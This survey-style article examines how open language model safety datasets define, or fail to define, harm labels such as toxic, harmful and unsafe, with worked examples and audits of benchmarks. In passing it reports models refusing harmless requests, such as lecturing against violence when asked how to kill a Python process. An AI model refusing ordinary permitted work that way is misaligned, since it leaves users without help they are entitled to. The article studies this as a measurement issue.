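# Inconsistent and undefined harm categories in open language model safety datasets

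## What a harm label consists of

A safety dataset for language models is a collection of texts that people or programs have sorted by whether they are harmful. Developers and researchers use these datasets to test language models (programs such as ChatGPT, which write text in reply to a prompt) and to train the filters that block dangerous requests. Many of the datasets are open, so anyone can download one, run a model on it and publish a score. Harmful texts are labeled "toxic" in one dataset, "harmful" in another and "unsafe" in a third. Only some dataset makers define the term they use, and the published definitions conflict often enough that two scores with the same name may describe different things.

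### How a dataset yields a score

Each item in a dataset is a prompt, a response, or a prompt with its response. The dataset's makers write an annotation guideline that tells annotators (crowdworkers, specialists, or sometimes a language model) how to label each item. The label may be just "safe" or "unsafe", or it may name a harm category such as "hate" or "fraud".

WildGuardTest, a test set from the Allen Institute for AI, is a fairly careful example of the routine. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, started with 1,725 prompt-response pairs. For each pair, three annotators judged separately whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was a refusal, and whether the response was harmful, and they could answer "unsure". The majority answer became the label, and the team dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. The team then ran GPT-4 over the set and manually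 inspected the items where its answer differed from the annotators'. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful responses, suggesting that annotators find it easier to judge whether a model refused than whether its response was harmful.

Testing a new model takes more steps, because nobody has labelled its responses yet. The tester sends the dataset's prompts to the model, and a judge, usually another language model or a classifier, decides which responses count as harmful. Some judges return a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, so the tester has to pick a threshold above which a response counts as harmful. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that researchers using Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity classifier, set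 this threshold study by study and often did not report it.

What remains is a division. Write J = 1 for a response that the judge counts as harmful and J = 0 for any other. Over n responses,

failure rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, study a version of this number from red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They distinguish the judge J from the success criteria s, an ideal rule that would sort every response correctly according to what the tester meant by undesirable behaviour. Testers want to draw conclusions about s, but they generally have only J, which may approximate s poorly.

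### Concept, construct and operationalisation

Counting harmful responses requires first deciding what "harmful" covers. Social scientists have long faced the same problem with terms like "democracy" and "ideology". The political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) set out a framework for addressing this problem in *Measurement Validity*, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted it to generative AI in *Position*.

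A harm label has four levels. The first is the background concept, which includes everything people mean by the harm term. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, the construct, which states what they intend to measure. They then turn the construct into something usable, such as a guideline, a classifier, a scoring rule or a way of adding up the results. Both this step and its product are called operationalisation. Annotators or programs then apply the operationalisation to actual items to produce labels and scores, which are the fourth level.

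Wallach and colleagues work through the case of text that demeans social groups. The researcher first picks the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. A definition based on "dehumanizing or offensive associations" leaves much open to interpretation, so the researcher then names linguistic patterns that a reader could identify, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The amount of demeaning text is measured as the number of times these patterns occur in a model's output. After completing the definition, the researcher chooses between crowdworkers, sociolinguists and members of the groups as annotators, writes a guideline with examples and counterexamples, and runs a pilot to find out where annotators misread it.

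Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often go straight from a concept to an instrument for measuring it, without first defining the concept explicitly. The definition is then implicit in the guideline or the classifier, where it is hard for people outside the field to examine and challenge.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers claim it measures. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) divides it into several questions. Does the operationalisation capture every relevant part of the construct? Do its scores agree with other validated measurements of the same construct? Do they accidentally pick up some other property, as a count of demeaning text would if it rose with any hostile remark? Do they predict what they should, and what are the consequences of using them? The answers are matters of degree, so construct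 validity is not simply present or absent.

Their example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows how a clear rule can measure the wrong thing. The documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, a rule that anyone can apply. But police arrest some innocent people and never arrest some guilty ones, so the rule measures arrests rather than reoffending. Its scores will still agree with those of any other tool that makes the same substitution. Agreement between two safety scores is suspect for the same reason when both come from the same classifier.

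A definition can also be precise but worthless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this definition without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. Critics of a harm score can therefore question either the construct or the way the makers operationalised it, and each needs its own defence.

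### The choices hidden in one label

The most consequential choice is whether annotators label the prompt, the response or the pair. Among the test sets that Rao and colleagues gathered, ToxicChat (2,853 requests from an online chatbot demo) and OpenAI's moderation dataset (1,680 prompts) have labels for prompts only. In BeaverTails, a large manually annotated set, each response has a harmfulness label according to *PAM* (2025), whereas *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes annotators assessing each question-answer pair. The two methods may produce the same labels in practice, but a reader who takes "pair" literally could expect a harmful question with a polite refusal to count as unsafe.

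A harm label does not show whether a model refused a harmless request by mistake, so Rao and colleagues had annotators answer a separate question about refusal. In their example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model that responds with a short lecture against violence has given a harmless but useless answer.

Harm labels also differ in who would be harmed. WildGuard's 13 subcategories include private information about individuals, sensitive information about organisations, copyright violations and mental health crises, so the victim may be a stranger, a company, an author or the user. A dataset that counts only harm to people would label a leaked company memo as safe. The victim's identity also separates toxicity from hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues describe toxicity as rude or unreasonable language in general and hate speech as language that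 targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, so an insult to somebody's driving can be toxic without being hate speech.

Binary labels mostly ignore severity. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, BeaverTails annotators marked an output "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Those categories range from "non-violent unethical behavior" to terrorism, and a risk in either makes the output "unsafe". (*BeaverTails* (2023) concedes that some of the 14 overlap considerably and that the list may be incomplete.) A numerical score does not solve this problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a higher score from Perspective API does not mean worse content. The Aegis safety dataset openly marks ambiguous cases as "Needs Caution", but anyone who wants a single unsafe rate from it must still decide whether to count those cases as unsafe.

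Finally, annotators and judges can consider only the context they are given. The meaning of a sentence depends on who is speaking, to whom, and what came before. For example, "Yes, that's fine" could be harmless or harmful depending on the question it answers. Some judges are given very little context. LibrAI-LongFormer-harm, which Rao and colleagues describe, reads the response without the prompt, while MD-Judge reads both.

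### Ten exchanges and two unsafe rates

An invented example shows how much the choice of unit alone can affect the labels. Ten people each send a model one request, and two teams label the ten exchanges. Under Team A's guideline, annotators mark an exchange unsafe if the user requests something that would injure or wrong somebody. Under Team B's, they mark it unsafe if the response, read with the request, would injure or wrong somebody or help the user to do so.

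| | Request | Response | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to get into a neighbour's email | Refuses | unsafe | safe |
| 2 | An insulting poem about an ethnic group | Writes it | unsafe | unsafe |
| 3 | A message to frighten a former partner | Refuses | unsafe | safe |
| 4 | How to forge a doctor's note | Explains how | unsafe | unsafe |
| 5 | How to shoplift unnoticed | Talks about what theft costs shops, gives no method | unsafe | safe |
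| 6 | A journalist's home address | Refuses | unsafe | safe |
| 7 | How to kill a Python process | Explains how | safe | safe |
| 8 | Whether two medicines are safe together | "Yes, that's fine" (they are not) | safe | unsafe |
| 9 | A summary of a war | Summarises it | safe | safe |
| 10 | A bread recipe | Gives one | safe | safe |

Team A reports that 60% of the exchanges are unsafe and team B reports 30%. They disagree on five exchanges out of ten, and every annotator on both teams followed the guideline correctly.

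Team A's figure describes the people who wrote the requests. If a new model refused requests 2 and 4 and got the pharmacology right, team B's rate would drop to zero, but team A's would stay at 60%. Anyone who used team A's figure to judge the model would wrongly conclude that the new one was no better.

The same table supports other rates. A tester who counts harmful responses to only the six harmful requests gets two out of six, or 33%. One who counts every failure to refuse those requests gets three, or 50%, because in exchange 5 the model neither refused nor helped. Chouldechova and colleagues write that most studies of jailbreaking (wording a request so that a model drops its restrictions) equate safety with refusal, and that other researchers increasingly question this. A judge that read the responses without the requests would miss exchange 8 and report 20%.

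The gap between harmful prompts and harmful responses also appears in real data. For WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues report 810 harmful prompts out of 1,756 (46%) but only 299 harmful responses out of 1,766 (17%). These totals differ slightly from the 1,725 pairs in their description, but by far too little to explain the gap. Neither percentage describes how a model behaves in ordinary use, because the team balanced the prompts and instructed models to refuse some of them and comply with others.

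### Missing, vague and conflicting definitions

People who complain that harm labels are "inconsistent" may have any of three faults in mind, and each calls for a different response.

A dataset may not define its harm labels. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, on all subjects and not only safety, and found that 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, leaving roughly one in five that did not. Without a definition, users cannot assess construct validity, because there is no stated construct to compare the score against. They can guess the meaning from the items or ask the dataset's makers.

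A definition may also be too vague to apply. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known benchmarks for stereotyping, both define a stereotype in general terms. Wallach and colleagues observe that this left crowdworkers to rely on their own understandings of the word, which could contradict each other. For example, annotators may disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group is still a stereotype, and the definitions do not settle it. A better guideline, with the hard cases decided in advance, would help here.

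Teams A and B had a different problem, which was that their definitions were clear but conflicted. More training for the annotators would not bring 60% and 30% closer together. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the situation to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new drug against three-year survival under the old one. Both figures may be accurate, but the comparison is still worthless. Such conflicts are to be expected with a word like "harm". Of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues that offered a definition, 47.8% dealt with something whose meaning is contested, and the review gives "harmlessness" as an example. Jacobs and Wallach argue that similar disputes about fairness are really about values, even when the participants treat them as disputes about measurement.

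Annotator agreement statistics can detect only some of these problems. Low agreement suggests a missing or vague definition, but annotators with similar backgrounds may agree well without any definition because they share the same assumptions. A conflict between two clear definitions does not show up in either dataset. Teams A and B could each report a perfect kappa, and a user would discover the conflict only by comparing their guidelines.

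## Finding out whether a dataset defines its labels

To compare two teams' guidelines, a user needs both, and finding them can take some searching. Dataset makers put their definitions in different places, and some never write any. A sentence can also be worded as a definition without settling any hard cases, so users have to test the definitions they find.

### Where definitions turn up

The first place to look for definitions is the dataset's paper, but its main text may give only category names. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) provides 80,000 harmless prompts that models might wrongly refuse, in ten categories such as violence, privacy and hate. The main text doesn't define these categories. Their definitions are in an appendix, inside the moderation prompt, the instructions the team gave to the language models that checked each item.

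If people labelled the items, they probably worked from an annotation guideline, which may be in an appendix, in the code repository or only on the authors' computers. Some datasets never had one. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 70 were written by hand, mostly by the papers' own authors. The smallest, ControversialInstructions, consists of 40 prompts that its authors wrote to test whether models will produce hate speech. Authors who write their own items do not have to explain to anyone else what "hate speech" covers, so there may be no guideline.

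The next place to look is the page from which people download the data. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, calls this page a dataset card. Half of the 144 datasets were only on GitHub, where a README file serves the same purpose. These pages change over time and can differ from what the makers announced, so it is worth copying the exact wording and noting the date. For example, the launch post for KORA, a child-safety benchmark, listed 25 risks, but *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) found 26 category definitions in KORA's repository in August 2026.

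Language models now write many of the items. Of the 102 datasets in the SafetyPrompts review that appeared from 2023 on, 21 consist entirely of model-generated text. For these, the prompt used to generate the items is part of the operationalisation, and a user should read it alongside any stated definition. The OR-Bench team got its starting material by prompting Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, for lists such as "20 hateful prompts that large language models will reject". This prompt doesn't define "hateful", so the category depends on how Mixtral interprets the word. It also ties the category to what other models refuse, although OR-Bench was created because models refuse prompts they should answer.

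In 2024, 34 of the 59 new datasets in the review took some or all of their items from older datasets. Unless the new team relabelled everything, the old labels still depend on the old definitions, so a dataset assembled from three older ones may contain three meanings of "toxic". The user then has to look up all three definitions and how the new team selected items.

If none of this turns up a definition, it is worth writing to the dataset's makers. Röttger and colleagues contacted the makers of every dataset that lacked a licence, and at least five added one. A definition is harder to add later than a licence, but a maker who still has the annotation guideline can send it.

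### Definitions that go in a circle

One of OR-Bench's ten categories is "harmful", which the moderation prompt defines as content involving "activities or substances that may lead to harmful outcomes", real or hypothetical. This definition is circular, because a judge must already know which outcomes are harmful to apply it. The definitions of "illegal", which covers illegal activities and illegal outcomes, and "unethical" have the same fault. The prompt also says that "unethical" covers requests that may have "ethical outcomes", which must be a slip.

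A quick test is to delete the category's name and closely related words from its definition, then check whether what remains is enough to decide a case. For "harmful", what remains is activities, substances and outcomes, which excludes almost nothing. "Self-harm" does better because its definition still includes suicide, cutting and eating disorders. "Hate" also does fairly well. The prompt doesn't define the word itself, but it lists the characteristics that count, such as race, religion and disability, and classifies abuse of other groups, such as chess players, as harassment.

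Some circular definitions involve more than one category. OR-Bench defines "privacy" in terms of illegal access to information "that should not be known to the public". This definition passes the crossing-out test, but anyone applying it must know what is illegal, and the entry for "illegal" does not help. They must also decide for themselves which information the public should not have.

It also helps to test the definition on an item from the dataset. OR-Bench's harmless prompts include one, in the category "harmful", that asks for motorcycle tricks that could cause serious injury if done wrong. Serious injury is a harmful outcome, so the definition covers this prompt, yet the benchmark counts it among those a model should answer. There are two likely explanations. The moderation prompt exempts requests made purely for knowledge, with no intention of carrying out or promoting the activity.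 The team also readmitted prompts that its judges had flagged if another model's answer to them looked safe. Either way, something other than the definition decided the label, and applying the exemption requires guessing whether the person asking intends to try the tricks.

Cui and colleagues used the majority vote of three model judges. They rejected Claude 3 Opus as too conservative because it agreed with the other judges only 53% to 56% of the time, whereas GPT-4 Turbo agreed with each of the other two judges more than 80% of the time. In one disputed case, a user asks for ways to make money that are "morally ambiguous but not necessarily illegal", and Claude called this toxic. The team settled the matter by choosing judges that agreed with one another. Claude may well have been overcautious, but nothing in the definition of "unethical" shows that it was wrong.

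OR-Bench still reports scores for the circular categories. On its separate set of toxic prompts, Llama 3 70B complied with 23.5% of those labelled "harmful" and 3.8% of those labelled "illegal". The published examples include a "harmful" prompt about how to damage the environment without facing consequences and an "illegal" prompt about how to falsify financial records without detection. Both prompts could plausibly fit either category. The gap of about 20 points may reflect a real difference in the model's behaviour or only the way the prompts were sorted, and readers cannot tell which from the definitions.

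A definition can be specific without suiting everyone. Cui and colleagues defend their approach by writing, correctly, that nobody can define "illegal" or "unethical" in a way that suits everyone in the world. They could still have used one country's criminal law. Many users would have disliked that choice, but they would have known what the label meant.

Definitions can also be empty without repeating the category's name. Egal and Taskin transcribe the definitions of 174 harm categories, and their entries for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, follow the pattern "Unacceptable responses concerning privacy". This names a topic but doesn't say what makes a response unacceptable. A one-line transcription may omit a longer standard, so anyone planning to use AILuminate should check the original. The entry for defamation in Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for flagging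 unsafe text, is much better because it requires the response to be "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". Two annotators could check those conditions separately and compare their answers.

A usable definition may still be a bad one. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety describes its "sexual" category as language related to anatomical organs, romantic relationships and sexual acts. Taken literally, this includes ordinary writing about anatomy or romance, such as a biology textbook or most wedding speeches. But a user can see this from the wording and decide not to use the definition, which OR-Bench's "harmful" label doesn't allow.

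### How often definitions are missing

Egal and Taskin come closest to counting missing definitions of harm, although their aim was to find out whether any harm taxonomy (a set of harm categories meant for use together) has a category for a child who tells a chatbot that somebody is hurting them. They found none in the 17 taxonomies they examined, nine from deployed safety systems and eight from research or child-safety frameworks. To check, they coded each definition by whether it describes the model's output, the user's intent or the user's own situation. Thirty of the 174 categories (17%) had no definition or one too thin to code.

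The thirty come from only four taxonomies. WildGuard and Safe-Child-LLM each define all 13 of their categories. Three more come from a 2026 child-safety framework by Haein Kong, and the last is the "Needs Caution" label in Nvidia's Aegis. The other 13 taxonomies had none. The 17% is therefore a poor guide to any particular dataset, because makers in this sample tended to define either nearly all of their categories or none.

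The total also depends on what Egal and Taskin counted as an adequate definition. They accepted any definition that let them tell what kind of thing it described, so "Unacceptable responses concerning privacy" passed because it is plainly about responses. A stricter coder who failed AILuminate's 12 categories would get 42 out of 174, or 24%. The total could also be too high. The audit records WildGuard's 13 subcategories as having no published definition, but an auditor could miss definitions in an appendix. If WildGuard's definitions were published somewhere, the total falls to 17, or 10%. Anyone relying on WildGuard's subcategories should check the WildGuard paper, including its appendices.

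Egal and Taskin did all the coding themselves and acknowledge that nobody outside the project has checked it. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, the audit classes all four definitions in ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, as definitions of output, although they describe what "the prompt" must not contain or seek. This does not affect the count of thirty, but it shows that a third coder might have been useful. The sample also includes company policies and commercial filters, so the 17% is not an estimate for open datasets.

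Bean and colleagues used a much larger sample and selected it more carefully, but they studied language model benchmarks in general. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They used a small language model to cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. About 97 of those papers did not define what they measured.

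Their 47.8% figure for contested definitions has two different bases. In the results, it is a share of the benchmarks that gave a definition, which makes about 166 with contested definitions. In the recommendations, it is a share of all benchmarks, which would make about 213. The first is more likely, since the base is explicit in the results.

Neither figure is specific to safety. Alignment benchmarks, the nearest category, made up 8.1% of the sample, or about 36 papers. Bean and colleagues write that such benchmarks "often" have contested definitions, but give no number. The share of safety benchmarks without a definition could therefore be well above or below the overall 22%. It may be higher among open safety datasets, because the conference sample excludes work that never passed peer review. Of the 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts, 32 were accompanied only by a preprint or a blog post.

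One reviewer coded each paper, and a second person converted the answers into simpler options for the statistics. When reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.524 over 30 questions. Agreement may have been higher or lower on the question of whether a paper defines its subject. A reviewer might also answer "yes" to that question when the definition is circular.

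### Risks covered and risks left out

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and reported that only 72 (34%) "explicitly specify the risks they uncover". That figure is not a count of missing definitions, so it does not mean that the other 138 (66%) never specify which harms they test for.

The context suggests otherwise. The sentence is part of a recommendation that benchmark makers document their known blind spots. The examples that follow it are weaknesses, such as test items that may already have been in a model's training data, and the recommendation ends by praising the idea of a jailbreak benchmark that openly excludes attacks spread over several turns of conversation. "Uncover" almost certainly means "leave uncovered". On that reading, 66% of the benchmarks do not spell out the risks they leave out,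 and the figure doesn't measure how many define the risks they include. The team's coding data, which is online, could confirm this reading.

A more relevant finding from Yu and colleagues' survey is that 79 benchmarks, or 38%, explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. The other 62% may still have definitions. Teams A and B, in the example of the ten exchanges, wrote clear definitions but would belong to the 62% because they devised these themselves. Conversely, a benchmark could cite a company's usage policy without explaining which parts of it the annotators applied.

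Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as "indicative trends". Another reason for care with their numbers is that two of the four results in a worked example do not follow from the inputs. The example multiplies the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. For violence and extremism, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, but the table gives 0.0115. These errors do not affect the survey of the 210 benchmarks, but they suggest that nobody rechecked the tables.

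### Shared names with different meanings

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018 and records how each calculates its metrics. Benchmarks use the same names for different quantities. A "safety score" in one benchmark measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, while in another it is a weighted rating of medical safety. Some benchmarks compute an "attack success rate" by counting every successful jailbreak, while others count each attack strategy only once or grade the results by severity. The desirable direction can also change, since a high refusal rate is good on harmful requests but bad on OR-Bench's harmless ones.

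These are conflicts between metrics, which come a step after harm labels. Two benchmarks could define "harmful" the same way and calculate their safety scores differently, or define it differently and calculate scores the same way. Solanke writes that shared names "routinely" create false comparability but gives examples rather than a total, and concedes that a full count would strengthen the argument. The catalogue is a single-author preprint, and its mention of an extraction prompt suggests that a language model did some of the reading. The paper also puts the share of benchmarks available only as preprints at 36%, although its table lists 46 out of 195, or 24%. The larger figure presumably leaves out benchmarks whose place of publication is unknown. The examples are easy to check and more reliable than the general claims based on them.

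The best evidence of conflicts between the harm categories themselves is in the appendix to Egal and Taskin's audit, which lists the definitions one after another. OpenAI's moderation service defines "hate" by race, gender, ethnicity and similar characteristics, and "harassment" as harassing language towards any target. Google's safety filters for Gemini nearly reverse the two, defining harassment as harmful comments about someone's identity or protected attributes, and hate speech as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane". An insult about someone's driving would probably count as harassment under OpenAI's definitions and as hate speech under Google's. Egal and Taskin code all of these definitions as descriptions of output, so the conflict does not affect any of their totals.

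Other researchers mention the problem without measuring it. Röttger and colleagues write that safety "lacks a unifying definition", and *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar remark about toxicity and harmful content. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports at least ten non-equivalent labelling schemes in its corpus but does not count definitions.

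| Catalogue | Sample | Missing definitions | Conflicting definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | 144 open safety datasets | No count | Remark only |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 benchmarks on all subjects | Counted, with no separate figure for safety | Counted contested definitions, not conflicts between benchmarks |
| Yu and colleagues | 210 safety benchmarks | Counted only those with an outside basis | No count |
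| Solanke | 195 safety benchmarks | No count | Examples of conflicting metrics, no total |
| Egal and Taskin | 174 categories in 17 taxonomies | Counted 30 too thin to code or absent | No count, but the definitions are there to compare |

No study appears to have counted missing or conflicting definitions of harm across open safety datasets, although one with an unexpected title would be easy to miss. Claims that most of these datasets do or do not define their labels therefore have no count to support them.

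SafetyPrompts would be the obvious place to start counting the datasets that define their labels. Two of its authors reviewed each candidate dataset, and they published a spreadsheet with 23 pieces of information about each one they included. The list is incomplete. It was built from 44 datasets the team already knew, 51 that other people suggested and 49 found by following references, and it stops in December 2024. Röttger and colleagues chose not to judge the datasets' quality, because a dataset that suits one purpose may not suit another. That is a good reason not to rank them, but whether a dataset defines its labels does not depend on its purpose. Another team could add a column quoting each definition in full, and have two people decide independently whether it would settle a borderline case.

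## Telling toxic, harmful and unsafe apart

Once a user has found a definition, they need to work out which property it describes. "Toxic", "harmful" and "unsafe" can refer to three different constructs, though many writers treat them as near-synonyms.

In the narrow sense, a text is toxic if its wording or tone is rude, insulting or threatening, and a reader can usually tell this from the text alone. A text is harmful if it hurts people or helps somebody do harm. Judging this requires knowledge of the world, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together. A text is unsafe if it breaks a stated policy, so nobody can check an "unsafe" label without seeing that policy. For example, developers train guard models to flag text that breaks a written list of rules.

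Papers don't always use the terms this way. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Safety*, come close to the narrow sense of toxicity when they describe it as language "inherently harmful in tone or intent", whether or not it is accurate. But they define safety as responsible development and use that avoids harm, with no reference to a policy. Readers therefore have to check whether a paper uses "unsafe" to mean "against a policy" or just "harmful".

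### Four answers about a prize letter

Suppose a user asks a model for a letter telling pensioners that they have won a prize and must pay a small fee to collect it. The table shows four possible responses. The "safe" and "unsafe" labels are based on a policy whose only rule is a ban on helping with fraud.

| | Helps with the fraud | Gives no help |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | Writes a warm, well-spelled letter asking for the fee: not toxic, harmful, unsafe | Declines kindly and explains how to report prize scams: not toxic, not harmful, safe |
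| Rude | Calls the user a halfwit, then writes the letter: toxic, harmful, unsafe | Calls the user a halfwit and writes nothing: toxic, not harmful, safe |

One tester counts toxic responses and another counts harmful ones. Each finds two out of four and reports a rate of 50%, but they agree on only two of the four responses, which is no better than chance. A reader who saw only the two rates might think they measured the same thing.

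The polite letter is the response most likely to cost somebody money, but toxicity scoring does not detect that harm. Politeness helps such a letter work, so a model could get better at writing them without scoring worse on a toxicity test.

"Harmful" and "unsafe" match in this table only because of the policy. If the company adds a rule against insulting users, the rude refusal becomes unsafe and the unsafe rate rises from 50% to 75%, although no response has changed. A policy can also forbid things that are neither toxic nor harmful. The maker of a homework app for children might ban all mention of alcohol, and a recipe that uses wine would then count as unsafe.

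The "not harmful" label for the rude refusal is debatable. Shi and colleagues write that an accurate but aggressively phrased answer may still cause significant harm, and they mention mental health support as a high-stakes setting. If hurt feelings count as harm, three of the four responses are harmful and toxicity becomes one kind of harmfulness. The table excludes hurt feelings because one "halfwit" from a chatbot does little damage to most people. An annotation guideline should specify whether hurt feelings count.

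Hateful content and offensive language also often occur separately in real text. *THOS* (2023) introduces a set of tweets with separate labels for hate and offensive language. About 55% of the tweets labelled as hate speech contained no offensive language, and much of the offensive language was not hateful. A joke about skin colour, for example, can be hateful without swearing, so a filter that looks for offensive words would miss much of the hate speech.

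### Three definitions of toxicity

Two surveys of language model research show how loosely specialists use the word "toxicity". Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, define it as "harmful and destructive behaviors or attitudes" in relationships, workplaces and other social settings, which describes people's conduct better than it describes text. Their list of toxic language includes insults, hate speech, pornographic content, suggestions that lead to self-harm, and directions for seeking illegal goods or services, which can be politely worded. A year later, Shi and colleagues tie toxicity to tone or intent and put weapons, misinformation campaigns and deepfakes under a separate heading, "misuse". Seven people worked on both surveys, so the difference does not come from rival schools of thought.

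*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) is a benchmark that tests many models on the same broad range of tasks. It uses "toxicity" as an umbrella term for hate speech, violent speech and abusive language. The HELM team concedes that it has no more precise definition, partly because it wanted to apply one measurement across very different tasks. It also concedes that the evaluation lacks context and doesn't make clear who decides what is toxic. The scores come from Perspective API, which *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes has its own definition, based on rudeness likely to make someone leave a discussion.

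Whether the polite prize letter is toxic depends on the definition. Shen and colleagues count manipulation as toxicity, so the letter is toxic under their definition. HELM's definition excludes it because it is not hateful, violent or abusive. The answer is unclear under the definition by Shi and colleagues. The words "or intent" allow the letter to count as toxic because of its unfriendly intent, despite its friendly tone, but they probably would not count it because they have a separate heading for misuse.

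The definition by Shen and colleagues also covers more than the tests they recommend. The four datasets they list in their survey for task-specific toxicity evaluation all deal with offensive language, bullying or personal attacks. None of them tests whether a model gives directions for buying illegal goods, although they count such directions as toxic. They also list hate speech as toxic language, but discuss the tests for it under bias.

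### Hateful, offensive and abusive

Researchers who built filters for social media had similar trouble with an older set of terms. *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media* (2020) observes that people commonly use "offensive language" and "abusive language" interchangeably, as general terms for everything undesirable. Researchers who did distinguish the terms disagreed about how they relate to each other.

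A calmly worded tweet might argue that members of some religion should not be allowed to live in a town. The tweet would be offensive under Jay and Janschewitz's 2008 scheme, in which hateful language is a subtype of offensive language, alongside vulgar and pornographic language. In the dataset that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, annotators had to choose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "neither", so a tweet labelled as hate speech cannot also be labelled offensive. In *THOS* the two labels are independent, and the tweet would be hateful but probably not offensive. A count of "offensive" tweets would therefore include all hate speech under the 2008 scheme, none in Davidson's dataset, and some in *THOS*.

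Davidson's dataset contains about 24,800 tweets. *Beyond Toxic* (2023) gives the shares as 5.8% hate speech, 77.4% offensive and 16.8% neither. The team found the tweets by searching for terms from a list of hateful words, so these shares are not estimates for Twitter as a whole. But according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), crowdworkers were instructed to judge the whole tweet and its likely context, and not to decide based on any particular word, however offensive.

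In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared this dataset with five others. To match the "toxic" label used elsewhere, they merged Davidson's "hate speech" and "offensive" into a general category called "toxicity", and noted in a footnote that "aggression" or "abuse" would have been alternative names. In this dataset, 5.8% of the tweets are labelled hateful and 83.2% fall into the merged category, so the second figure could equally have been reported as a rate of toxicity, aggression or abuse.

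Founta and colleagues began a larger Twitter dataset in 2018 with a wider choice of labels. *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (2020) lists these as offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. After analysing how far the classes overlapped, Founta's team kept only abusive, hateful, spam and normal. This was a sensible response to annotators who could not tell the labels apart, but "abusive" in the finished dataset may cover tweets that another team would call offensive or aggressive.

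Later researchers merged these labels again. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) combined Founta's abusive and hateful tweets with sexist and racist tweets from another dataset, and treated them all as "toxic", to test whether a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments would work elsewhere. Founta's dataset has 27,150 abusive tweets and 4,965 hateful ones. Unless testers balance such a mixture, a good score mostly reflects success with abuse and could hide poor performance on hate.

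Fortuna and colleagues compared the categories in their six datasets by converting each message into a list of numbers representing its words, averaging the messages in each category, and measuring the distances between the averages. Categories with similar averages contain similar language. The hate speech categories lay fairly close to one another, with some exceptions, but the umbrella categories did not. "Toxic" in a set of Wikipedia comments from a 2018 Kaggle competition was far from "aggression" in TRAC, a set of Facebook posts, although both words are supposed to cover bad online behaviour in general.

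Some of that distance could come from the sources, since people write differently on Wikipedia and Facebook. However, the Kaggle category was closer to the merged "toxicity" category from Davidson's tweets, so categories from different platforms are not always far apart. These averages also reflect topic. "Racism" in one dataset was close to TRAC's "aggression", which may mean only that both sets contain many posts about race or religion. The experiment shows that the umbrella labels cover different language, but not how much of the difference is due to their definitions.

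The guidelines are a more direct reason for doubt. Fortuna and colleagues found no specific definitions for the Kaggle categories. The competition's instructions present "obscene", "insult", "threat" and "identity hate" as types of toxicity, yet 317 comments are labelled obscene but not toxic, and 301 are labelled insults but not toxic. TRAC defines covert aggression as "any text in which aggression is not overtly expressed", which, read literally, includes text with no aggression at all. The next sentence narrows this to indirect attacks, often in insincerely polite language, which gave annotators some guidance. Politeness can therefore be a sign of aggression in TRAC, but annotators using a definition of toxicity based on rudeness would tend to miss the same posts.

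Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, found the same variety in 63 datasets. They sorted the datasets mainly by the target of the abuse, separating attacks on individuals from attacks on groups. They put incivility in a separate class because dataset makers usually define it by the author's tone, not the substance of the message. They warn that researchers often cannot combine these datasets into larger ones. Even two teams with the same task may produce labels that do not match, because they write different annotation rules or apply the same rules differently.

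### What crowdworkers took "harmless" to mean

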